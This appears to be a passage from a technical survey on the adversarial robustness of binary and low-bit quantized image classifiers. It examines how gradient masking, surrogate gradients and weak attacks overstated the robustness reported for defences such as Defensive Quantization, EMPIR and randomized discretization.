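The next table compares the scaled attack with Auto-PGD using the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss and with the gradient-free Square attack, both of which should also withstand saturation.

| Network | PGD | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | Square | PGD with scaling |
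|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 6.32% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 8.23% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.38% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

The last column uses the Jacobian method, and the Hessian method gave nearly the same figures. None of these networks had any meaningful robustness at this budget. Attacks using the DLR loss found most of the missing adversarial examples, so AutoAttack would have exposed the masking. Square did much worse when the activations were binary as well as the weights, perhaps because rounding the activations hides small changes in the scores. On the ResNet-18, Square was weaker than unscaled PGD, so comparing those two attacks would not have revealed any masking.

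The attack needs little scaling, which supports saturation as the cause. In a separate test on the ResNet-18 with binary weights, Gupta and Ajanthan set β from the probability limit ρ alone. Accuracy was 9.61% with ρ = 10⁻¹⁵, 0.04% with 10⁻⁹ and 0.00% with 10⁻⁵, so the wrong labels needed only enough probability to register numerically.

In the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, however, saturation did not erase the gradient, since virtually every pixel value had a nonzero gradient before scaling. The fall from 8.57% to 0.03% therefore probably came from a better gradient direction, as in the example with a third label.

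On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units, scaled PGD also changed the predicted label more often than the combinatorial attack IProp at every budget tested. Integer programming was therefore not necessary to find the missed adversarial examples that Khalil and colleagues had identified.

### What adversarial training adds

Gupta and Ajanthan also attacked ResNet-18 networks that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Three of them had binary weights, each produced by a different training method.

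| Network | PGD | Scaled, Jacobian method | Scaled, Hessian method | β fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73% | 47.17% | 48.54% | 61.27% |
| Binary weights, BC | 41.29% | 39.35% | 39.34% | 54.24% |
| Binary weights, GD-tanh | 42.77% | 42.14% | 42.30% | 56.78% |
| Binary weights, MD-tanh-S | 41.34% | 40.76% | 40.67% | 54.22% |

The adversarially trained binary networks kept 39% to 42% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% at full precision, so binary weights reduced robustness by five to eight points. The robustness came from the training, since a ResNet-18 with binary weights had kept 0% accuracy without it. Scaling the logits made little difference because adversarially trained networks are less confident. The average length of ψ was 0.233 for an adversarially trained network and 0.006 for the ordinary one with binary weights. The last column shows that a poor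 choice of β made the attack 13 or 14 points weaker, because it shrank logits that were not too large.

These figures are still upper bounds, but the exact value can be computed for small binary networks. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed how to write a network of on/off units as a logical formula without approximation. A solver can then either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made this fast enough for convolutional networks with binary weights and activations, so they could compare PGD's results with the exact values. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each network used the same surrogate for its activations during training and the attack.

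| Surrogate | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped identity | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Slope of the tanh function | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Slope of tanh, with its width tuned during training | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, also trained on the solver's adversarial examples | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the clipped identity, PGD overstated robust accuracy by a factor of two. Saturated logits are an unlikely explanation, because these networks classified only 35% to 39% of unaltered images correctly and were probably seldom very confident. The surrogate is the more likely cause, so temperature scaling alone may not be enough when activations are binary. It would be useful to run the scaled attack on these networks, because their true robust accuracy is known.

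The exact results do not show a general advantage for binary networks either. At 8/255, the best binary network had a proven accuracy of 22.55%, compared with about 20% for full-precision networks of similar design. At 2/255, it had 30.49%, compared with more than 41%.

### Networks for ImageNet

Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and add scale factors to the layers between, because this improves accuracy. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against such networks, and that temperature scaling did not improve the attacks. Galloway and colleagues had seen a similar effect on MNIST, where a learned scale factor removed most of the apparent robustness to FGSM.

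Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, tested seven ways of making a ResNet-18 binary against ten attacks, without temperature scaling. They measured accuracy only on images that each network had classified correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, PGD reduced the accuracy of the binary networks to 0–4.6% and that of the full-precision network to 7.9%. On ImageNet, the binary networks were more accurate under attack, at 5.7–26.3% compared with 2.5% for the full-precision network.

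The ImageNet comparison used a budget of 0.003 because the binary networks' accuracy fell to 0% at 0.03. The smaller budget is less than one step on the 0–255 scale, so an attacker who must submit an ordinary 8-bit image could not stay within it. The result is therefore compatible with Gupta and Ajanthan's complete success on ImageNet.

Saturation is probably not the main reason for the reversal. C&W, which works on the logits, also left the binary networks more accurate than the full-precision one (40% to 68%, compared with 27%). But all the white-box attacks used surrogates for the binary activations, and Jia and Rinard's results show how misleading these can be.

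Zhao and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data matters. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full-precision network was more robust when trained on 6,000 images per class, while the binary network was more robust with 1,200. They measured robustness with PGD alone, so the result could reflect a change in gradient masking as well as in robustness. A later version of *ARBiBench* covers more network designs and, like the earlier version, finds binary networks less robust on small datasets and more robust on large ones.

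### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Temperature scaling doesn't appear to have become a routine part of testing, and the fault it corrects is still reported as robustness. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained full-precision networks with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature, then removed the division for testing and attacks. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained at temperature 1 had 0% accuracy and one trained at temperature 100 had 94.29%. The paper presents this as improved robustness and argues that attacking at temperature 1 does not shrink the gradient.

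Saturation of the softmax is a better explanation for the robustness to PGD. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 has to learn much larger logits to become confident, and these saturate the softmax when the division is removed. The same network had 37.32% accuracy under C&W, so most of its robustness to PGD came from gradient masking. This figure probably still overstates its robustness, because C&W also left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, which PGD had reduced to zero. An attacker could test the saturation explanation by dividing the logits by 100 again during the attack.

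Several studies of binary networks from 2026 use search or proof instead of gradients, which avoids both saturation and surrogates. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) expresses the search for an adversarial example as a quadratic problem over binary variables. Its solvers found that flipping a few pixels in a black-and-white MNIST digit could change the label. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) develops hardware for problems of this form. Finding an adversarial example this way proves that the network is vulnerable, but a heuristic search that finds none, like a failed PGD attack, does not prove robustness.

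*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact check for a narrower threat, a patch of one uniform shade covering part of an MNIST digit. Because only the shade varies, the network's prediction can change only at shades where a unit in the first hidden layer flips. The check therefore needs to consider only the ranges between those shades.

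*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that replace multiplication with memory lookups on thermometer-coded inputs. Changes to the input that cross no threshold have no effect on these networks, but the paper notes that this protects only small regions around an input. It measures the encoding's sensitivity with random changes, which it explicitly does not count as attacks. For one standard design, it derives a robustness guarantee from the size of the correct label's lead.

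## Results for low-bit networks and mixed-precision ensembles

For networks with two to eight bits per value, some researchers report that fewer bits increase robustness and others that they reduce it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's budget and in whether and when the network had adversarial training, and from attacks that lacked a useful gradient or loss.

### Small changes vanish and larger ones grow

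Rounding an activation, like rounding a pixel, can remove an attacker's change or enlarge it. For example, rounding the output of ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, to three bits gives eight levels 0.857 apart, with the lowest threshold at 0.43.

Which effect is stronger depends on where the activations lie. If they were spread evenly, a change of 0.1 would push 12% of them over a threshold and move each of those by 0.857. The average change would still be 0.1, but rounding would almost triple the ℓ2 distance between the layer's outputs, because that distance gives large jumps more weight. In a real layer, many activations are exactly 0 and have to rise by 0.43 before their rounded value changes. Rounding can therefore reduce the distance when the attack is small.

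In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared the activations of 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions after the first layer of a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more units per layer). Three-bit rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together at perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and pushed them further apart at larger budgets.

The usual budget of 8/255 already exceeds that threshold, and the relative change grows through later layers. Lin and colleagues found that it grew more with fewer bits. With five-bit activations, their Wide ResNet's clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.7%, but its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 fell from 39.3% to 30.2%.

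Rounding the weights introduces errors that can grow in the same way, even without an attacker. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) treats the rounding error in a layer's weights as a matrix, ΔW. The largest singular value of ΔW limits how far the error can move the layer's output, relative to the length of the layer's input.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's change small enough for rounding to remove it. Their method limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a change can't grow if every layer's constant is 1 or less, but it could grow 165-fold through 28 layers with constants of 1.2.

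For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W. Computing this throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty instead:

total loss = usual loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖², summed over the layers

I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are 1, which means the layer doesn't stretch its input.

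The limit does not cover the quantizer itself, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. For levels a distance Δ apart, the best general bound is

|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + Δ

so even a tiny change can still become a jump of one full level. The penalty may make such jumps rarer, but it gives no guarantee of robustness.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without Defensive Quantization (β = 0.001). The attack was FGSM at 8/255, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding.

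| Activation bits | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, FGSM | Defensive, no attack | Defensive, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

With the penalty, rounding no longer did harm. Most of the gain over an ordinary network came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision figure by almost ten points. Rounding then added at most 2.7 points.

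However, FGSM takes only one step. Lin and colleagues also ran PGD and transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained VGG-16. These tests used one-bit activations, a stronger penalty and the same budget of 8/255.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with the defence | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 52% | 43% | 91% |
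| The same, with the defence | 63% | 50% | 92% |
| PGD adversarial training | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| The same, with the defence | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the defence left 4% accuracy under PGD and made the network more vulnerable to transferred examples. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD by six or seven points. That gain is uncertain because Lin and colleagues used a single surrogate and an attack of ten steps of 1/255, too few for a pixel to cross from one limit of the budget to the other. The exact results for binary networks in the previous section show how much a single surrogate can overstate robustness when activations have one bit.

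Lin and colleagues report a clearer case of gradient masking in their appendix. They reproduced an earlier defence that passed activations through the tanh function before rounding them. They used two bits and PGD adversarial training, and compared the result with a ReLU6 version.

| Network | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Two bits, tanh | 71.03% | 61.57% |
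| Two bits, ReLU6 | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network was more accurate under the white-box attack than under the transferred one, even though the transferred attack should have been weaker. Tanh flattens for large inputs, and its slope at 3 is only 0.01. STE replaces the slope of the rounding step but not the slope of tanh, so little gradient gets through a saturated unit. The ReLU6 network did not show this pattern and was slightly less robust than the full-precision network.

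### From four bits to one

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared networks quantized to one to four bits under five attacks. FGSM, BIM (PGD without a random start) and C&W used STE gradients. ZOO and SPSA use only the model's outputs. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount and measures the effect, while SPSA changes all of them at once in random directions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with quantized weights and activations. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a budget of about 0.03, while C&W and ZOO had no fixed limit.

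| Attack | Full precision | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| FGSM | 12% | 18% | 19% | 66% |
| BIM | 7% | 6% | 6% | 66% |
| C&W | 3% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 73% | 83% | 56% |

STE gave BIM a good enough direction to break the two- and four-bit networks almost as thoroughly as the full-precision network. ZOO failed, even though it can make large changes. Its tiny probes usually leave every activation in the same bin, giving a measured slope of zero, but occasionally push one over a threshold, giving an enormous slope. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% at every bit width, which suggests that quantizing the activations caused the failure.

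The perturbations in ZOO's successful examples on the two-bit network were much smaller than those in C&W's, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.13 compared with 0.60. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO estimated the gradient better when it succeeded. A simpler explanation may be that most of the "successes" needed no change, since the network misclassified 13% of the images before the attack and 17% after it.

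The one-bit network resisted BIM but not SPSA at the same budget, so adversarial examples existed for at least half the images on which BIM failed. SPSA and C&W both use the correct logit's margin over the highest other logit, whereas BIM uses the ordinary loss. Saturated logits may therefore have contributed to BIM's failure, as they did for the binary networks in the previous section.

Adversarial examples made at one precision often failed at another. Bernhard and colleagues give two explanations. The first, which they call quantization shift, is that rounding maps the original and altered values to the same level, which cancels the attack. The second is their finding that the gradients of networks with different precisions were nearly perpendicular.

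Neither explanation implies that the quantized networks are robust, since direct attacks on them succeeded. Some of the poor transfer may also be due to the researchers training each network separately, rather than to rounding. Testing transfer between two separately trained full-precision networks would have shown how much separate training matters. Rehman and Shafique found that examples transferred from a full-precision EEG classifier to its 8-bit version worked as well as a direct attack.

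### Where adversarial training comes in the pipeline

A network can lose its robustness during quantization if training continues on ordinary images. Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished network. Quantization-aware training rounds them in every forward pass during training, so that the weights adapt. Li, Meng and colleagues (*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, 2024) argue that earlier studies disagreed because they combined these methods with adversarial training at different stages, or did not use adversarial training at all.

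The tests of these combinations used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under the same PGD attack at 8/255 for the network with four-bit weights and activations and for the full-precision network.

| When the rounding happened | Starting weights | 4 bits, no attack | 4 bits, PGD | Full precision, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | Ordinary | 87.91% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| After training | Adversarially trained | 76.16% | 47.84% | 46.43% |
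| During ordinary training | Ordinary | 91.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| During ordinary training | Adversarially trained | 88.95% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| During adversarial training | Random | 72.17% | 45.83% | 46.83% |
| During adversarial training | Ordinary | 64.95% | 50.29% | 41.25% |
| During adversarial training | Adversarially trained | 76.18% | 48.48% | 46.34% |

Rounding an adversarially trained network preserved its robustness. Further training on ordinary images destroyed that robustness even at full precision, so the extra training caused the loss, not the rounding. Quantization-aware training therefore has to keep using adversarial examples if the network is to stay robust, which Li and colleagues estimate adds about seven times the usual training computation. They also trained the quantized network to imitate a robust one, which avoids generating new adversarial examples. At four bits,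 this gave 45.10% accuracy under PGD.

Bit width mattered much less than the order of the stages. Li and colleagues conclude that rounding an adversarially trained network to fewer bits after training reduces its robustness, but their own figures rise slightly, from 46.43% at full precision to 47.84% at four bits. The only large difference is in the sixth row, where accuracy under PGD was 37.14% at six bits and 50.29% at four. That could reflect a lucky training run or a weaker attack at four bits. Li and colleagues do not specify in the main text which surrogate they used to pass the gradient through the rounding.

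Using fewer bits helped against much weaker attacks. At 1/255, reducing the activations of an ordinarily trained network to two bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33 points, while reducing the weights to two bits raised it by seven. At 8/255 the benefit was gone. This fits the measurements by Lin and colleagues, in which rounding reduced the attacker's effect only up to about 3/255. Researchers testing the same network at 1/255 and at 8/255 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

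Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, give another reason for the conflicting results. Networks meant for graphics processors usually follow different quantization rules from networks meant for microcontrollers, and researchers do not always state which kind they tested.

### Voting across precisions

Since adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions, a defender might run a network at several precisions and compare the predictions. Bernhard and colleagues combined a full-precision network with four quantized ones, and had the ensemble produce a prediction only if at least four of the five agreed. On CIFAR-10 it produced predictions for 87% of unaltered images, and 90% of those were correct. The ensemble rejected or correctly classified 60% of C&W examples transferred from the full-precision network. The researchers did not attack the whole ensemble, and they accept that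 the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) built a similar defence, *EMPIR*, and did attack it as a whole. Their CIFAR-10 version has three networks, and the label with the most votes wins. One network has full precision, one has four-bit weights and two-bit activations, and one has two-bit weights and activations. The quantized networks were meant to supply robustness and the full-precision one to preserve clean accuracy. The ensemble needs less than 25% more computation and memory than a single full-precision network.

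| Attack | Single network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| C&W, 50 iterations | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| BIM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |

The last three attacks had a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. At that size, 40 steps of BIM or PGD should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost 0%, but both left more than 10%, so the attacks were too weak even without a defence. C&W has no limit on the size of its changes, so the 48.51% accuracy also reflects a failure of the attack.

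Tramèr and colleagues found that the published code already included a BPDA-style estimate of the gradient through the rounding. The problem was that the attack followed the gradients of only those networks that had voted for the winning label. The attack needs to fool two of the three networks at once. If all three are right at first and it fools one, that network's gradient drops out of the average, and the next steps, which are computed from only the other two, may undo the progress.

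Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the loss of that average. As with averaged probabilities in EOT, a network that already misclassifies the input has little influence on this gradient, but regains influence if its prediction moves back towards the correct class. After 100 steps, accuracy was 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 13.55% that Sen and colleagues had reported at 0.1. The change of objective is a more likely reason for the difference than the extra steps, because the earlier attack's 40 steps of 0.01 were already enough to cross the full range from −0.1 to 0.1 twice.

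Even the new objective did not match the defence exactly. If the three networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.98, 0.45 and 0.45, and a single wrong label gets the rest, the average favours the correct label but the vote picks the wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues knew of this mismatch and had planned to design a better loss if the simple one failed. An attacker thus needs a surrogate for the rounding and an objective that accounts for all the networks, but the objective does not have to match the defence exactly.

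### Patches that carry over between bit widths

An adversarial patch is a small square that the attacker can fill with any pattern, so it has no per-pixel budget. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) made patches on 32-bit networks and transferred them to quantized ones. The table shows how often LAVAN, a method that trains a patch on many images and positions, succeeded against a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

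| Patch size | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 86.43% | 83.24% | 76.22% | 73.08% |
| 12 × 12 | 95.56% | 90.10% | 86.19% | 84.89% |

A patch can change activations by far more than the distance between quantization levels, so rounding is unlikely to erase its effect. Shifting the smaller patch by 18 pixels or rotating it by 30 degrees still left a success rate of about 70% at two bits. Guesmi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the 32-bit and two-bit networks, which was 0.10 for the patch attack and 0.08 for PGD. Both values are low, but two unrelated directions would typically give about 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the gradients were still weakly aligned.

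These were transfer attacks, without a surrogate for the rounding. The patches that fooled the quantized networks prove that those networks are vulnerable, but the failed attacks are only weak evidence of robustness. On ImageNet, LAVAN's success rate against a ResNet-34 fell from 98.08% at 32 bits to 52.25% at two bits when the patch covered 8% of the image. The two-bit network may be harder to fool, or the patch may work better on the network it was made on. A patch optimised on the two-bit network with STE could distinguish these explanations.

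Guesmi and colleagues also propose a defence, QADT-R. It trains the network on patches made under simulated quantization, picks a new bit width at random for each training step, and adds noise to the training gradients. On CIFAR-10, LAVAN succeeded against QADT-R 28.5% of the time at 32 bits and 19.3% at two bits, compared with 51.4% and 39.7% against ordinary adversarial training on patches. With kinds of patch not used in training, LAVAN's success rate at two bits was 21.0% against QADT-R and 65.3% against ordinary patch training.

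The paper does not say whether these patches were optimised against the finished QADT-R network. If they came from another network, the results show resistance only to transferred patches. This distinction matters because the gradient noise, whose stated purpose is to disrupt an attacker's optimisation, exists only during training. An attacker who has the finished network can compute its gradients without that noise, use STE for the rounding, and average over bit widths and patch positions.

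The reported effect of bit width is also inconsistent. In the main CIFAR-10 results, the attack on QADT-R succeeded less often at lower precision, but in the test of the defence's separate components, the attack's success rate rose from 24.8% at 32 bits to 31.3% at 2 bits.

The paper's tests with ordinary PGD look too weak as well. At a budget of 0.03, a network with quantization-aware training but no adversarial training kept 52.64% accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues measured almost 0% at nearly the same budget. An adversarially trained full-precision network lost less than four points, compared with about 30 in Li and colleagues' test. Full-precision networks have no rounding to mask the gradient, so the attack probably had some other fault too.

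### Networks for microcontrollers

Microcontrollers usually run 8-bit networks, whose levels are close enough together for STE to work well. *Breaking TinyML* nevertheless treats the missing gradient as a barrier to white-box attacks and attacks a full-precision copy of the network instead. The attacker trains the copy on the labels that the device assigns to 50,000 images. The copy agrees with the target on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker then runs PGD on the copy at 8/255 and transfers the resulting adversarial examples to the device.

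The next table combines their figures with earlier ones they took from Costa and Pinto, who used the same kind of network. ZOO and Square use the model's scores, while Boundary and GeoDA use only the predicted label.

| Attack | Accuracy, 8 bits | Accuracy, full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| ZOO | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square, ℓ∞ version | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 7.7% |
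| GeoDA | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Three of the five attacks showed little or no difference between the two versions of the network, but an evaluator who ran only ZOO and Square would have called the 8-bit version robust. One likely reason is that an 8-bit network often rounds its output scores too, so a small change to the image may not change them at all. Attacks that use only labels don't depend on small changes in the scores.

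The copying attack worked equally well on the quantized and full-precision networks, within the margin of error of about three points for a test of 1,000 images. The results therefore do not support the conclusion in *Breaking TinyML* that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. The two networks differed instead in how well ZOO and Square performed. The copying attack does have a practical advantage, since collecting the labels took an estimated 3.4 hours on the slowest device, compared with 67.8 hours for Square. An attacker who can read the weights would not need a copy, and attacking the 8-bit network directly with STE would probably leave less than 38% accuracy.

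In *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) claim that quantization can itself defend a network. Their network has weights with three possible values and fits in 410 KB. They trained it with QKeras, a library for quantization-aware training, and present a proof that QKeras applies Jacobian regularization. This adds the squared size of the Jacobian to the training loss, which discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in its input.

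The proof does not establish this. It rests on the fact that training passes each layer's Jacobian backwards through the network, which is true of every network trained by backpropagation, including the full-precision one that Zakariyya and colleagues describe as lacking the defence. Using a Jacobian to compute a gradient does not penalise the Jacobian's size. Defensive Quantization, by contrast, adds an explicit penalty on the weights.

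The attacks do not settle the question either. Zakariyya and colleagues attacked the quantized network itself, but do not state which surrogate they used or whether they averaged over any randomness in the rounding. They varied the strength of PGD by using budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, each with seven steps of 2/255. Seven such steps can move a pixel by at most 14/255 from its starting value, so the attack could not use most of the largest budget.

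That comparison also used a version of the network trained with defensive distillation at a temperature of 50. Pintor and colleagues had broken this defence almost completely by fixing flaws in the attack. Even without a stronger attack, the three-valued network was not always better. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark network for small devices was generally more accurate, both with and without an attack.

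## Results for defences that add noise to quantization

Coarse rounding leaves some pixels close to a threshold, where a small change can flip them. Adding noise before rounding makes their rounded values random, so the attacker can't rely on any particular flip. But noise also smooths the defence's average output, which makes surrogate gradients more accurate.

### Randomised discretization

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, proposed a defence called RandDisc that works in front of an existing classifier, without retraining. It redraws each image in a few of the image's own colours:

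1. Pick 100 pixels at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to their colours.
2. Choose k of these noisy colours as centres, favouring colours far from the centres already chosen.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and replace the result with the nearest centre.

The pixels of an image tend to cluster around a few colours. The defence almost always assigns a pixel close to a cluster centre to that centre, so a small perturbation rarely changes the assignment. If a pixel is halfway between two centres, the defence picks one at random, and the attacker can only change the probability of each.

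Choosing the nearest centre gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and Liang also defined a soft version, RandMix. It replaces a noisy pixel u with a weighted average of the centres cⱼ:

Σⱼ cⱼ · exp(−α‖u − cⱼ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−α‖u − cⱼ‖²)

RandMix is a soft version of RandDisc and turns into it as α grows. The attack ran PGD using RandMix in both the forward and backward passes, averaging the gradient over fresh draws at each step, and then tested the resulting images on both RandMix and RandDisc. It took 40 steps with 20 draws per step on MNIST, and 10 steps with 100 draws per step on ImageNet.

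On MNIST at ε = 0.1, RandDisc with two centres had 94.4% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Gaussian noise alone did much worse than RandDisc. Most of the gain probably came from the rounding, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and a change of 0.1 moves few of them past the midpoint. The comparison doesn't include two-level rounding without noise, so it doesn't show that the noise helped. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, RandDisc lowered robustness.

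The ImageNet tests used 1,000 photographs, five centres and noise with a standard deviation of 32. The table gives accuracy under attack, with all budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| RandMix | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| RandMix with eight fixed colours | 51.7% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
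| RandMix, adversarially trained network | 62.9% | 54.2% | 39.5% |
| RandDisc | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Accuracy here was very low without the noise. Rounding did not improve accuracy at ε = 1 but more than doubled it at ε = 4. Fixed colours did worse than colours sampled from the image, though part of the gap may come from using eight centres instead of five, because robustness generally fell as the number of centres rose.

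Zhang and Liang also tested RandDisc against the three best attacks from a 2017 competition at ε = 8. For this test they used less noise, ten centres and an adversarially trained network. RandDisc kept 69% to 76% accuracy, far more than it kept against PGD at ε = 4. None of the three attacks was designed to defeat RandDisc, so these results are weak evidence of its robustness. In this setup, the defence reduced clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%.

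### Was the attack strong enough?

Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out that the attack on RandDisc used approximate gradients and could have been too weak, but they did not attack RandDisc themselves. The approximation could have weakened the attack because images that fool the soft version might not fool the hard one, or because the attack might do badly even against the soft version.

The first problem looks small, because RandDisc's accuracy under attack was within five points of RandMix's at every budget and was lower at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

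The second problem is more serious. Ten steps are few for attacking a random defence, and Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 against random transformations. Even the undefended network kept 2.3% accuracy at ε = 4, whereas the BPDA attacks in *DRIFT* brought four ImageNet networks to 0% through JPEG compression at the same budget. Zhang and Liang also tried another loss, based on the logits, and got similar results (26.4% for RandMix at ε = 4). The loss is therefore less likely to be the weakness, but the attack may still have used too few steps.

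The soft version is also steep. With centres at 0 and 1 and the paper's α of 40, its slope is 20 at a noisy pixel value of 0.5, 0.027 at 0.4 and 0.000009 at 0.3. When the attack averages over 20 draws, the draw closest to the threshold dominates each pixel's average, so the gradient is correct for the soft version but very noisy. An attacker could remove this source of variation by using the real rounding in the forward pass and the slope of its average output under the noise as the surrogate gradient. The problem should be milder on photographs, because the centres lie closer together.

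No one appears to have published a stronger attack on RandDisc, so its 29.4% at ε = 4 is still only an upper bound from a short attack in 2019.

### The certificate

Zhang and Liang also proved a lower bound on the defence's accuracy, which holds against every attack within a given budget. The proof compares the random images that the defence produces from a clean input with those it produces from a perturbed one. If the two distributions are nearly the same, no classifier can treat them very differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

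D(P‖Q) = Σᵤ P(u) · log( P(u) / Q(u) )

It is zero if they are identical. For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum.

Changing one pixel value by ε under Gaussian noise gives a divergence of ε²/(2σ²). The noise is independent for each value, so the divergences add up to at most Nε²/(2σ²) for an image with N values.

**Rounding.** Let u be the noisy image and v the rounded one. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence of the pair in two ways:

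D(u, v) = D(u) + D(v given u) = D(v) + D(u given v)

The same rule rounds both images, so u determines v and D(v given u) is zero. Since D(u given v) can't be negative, D(v) ≤ D(u), which means rounding cannot increase the divergence.

Rounding a pixel after adding Gaussian noise can greatly reduce the KL divergence between its original and perturbed distributions. With σ = 0.15 and a rounding threshold of 1/2, raising a pixel from 0 to 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.22 with noise alone but only 0.0025 after rounding, because both noisy values nearly always round to 0. Raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 still gives a divergence of 0.14 after rounding.

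RandDisc takes its centres from the image, so attackers can influence them too. With s sampled pixels and q colour channels, their influence on the centres adds at most sqε²/(2τ²) to the divergence.

**The label.** Let M be the margin on the clean image, meaning the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probabilities can differ when the divergence is small, implies that the perturbation lowers M by at most √(2D). The correct label therefore stays the most likely one if √(2D) < M, or

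D < M²/2

With a margin of 0.8, for example, the divergence must be below 0.32. A majority vote over enough runs then almost certainly returns the correct label.

The paper's numbered condition requires D − M²/2 to be greater than zero, which has the inequality reversed. As written, it would certify an image with no margin and a very large divergence. The derivation just before it gives the correct direction.

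Since M is at most 1, no image qualifies unless D is below 0.5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, noise alone gives a bound of 174 for the 784 pixels. Rounding lowers this to about 1.9 for an all-black image, which is still above 0.5. Zhang and Liang therefore shrank the image first by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, which can't enlarge the attacker's change. At ε = 0.1, this leaves about 49 pixels and a bound of 0.12 for the black image. They report that the certified accuracy was then consistently higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack.

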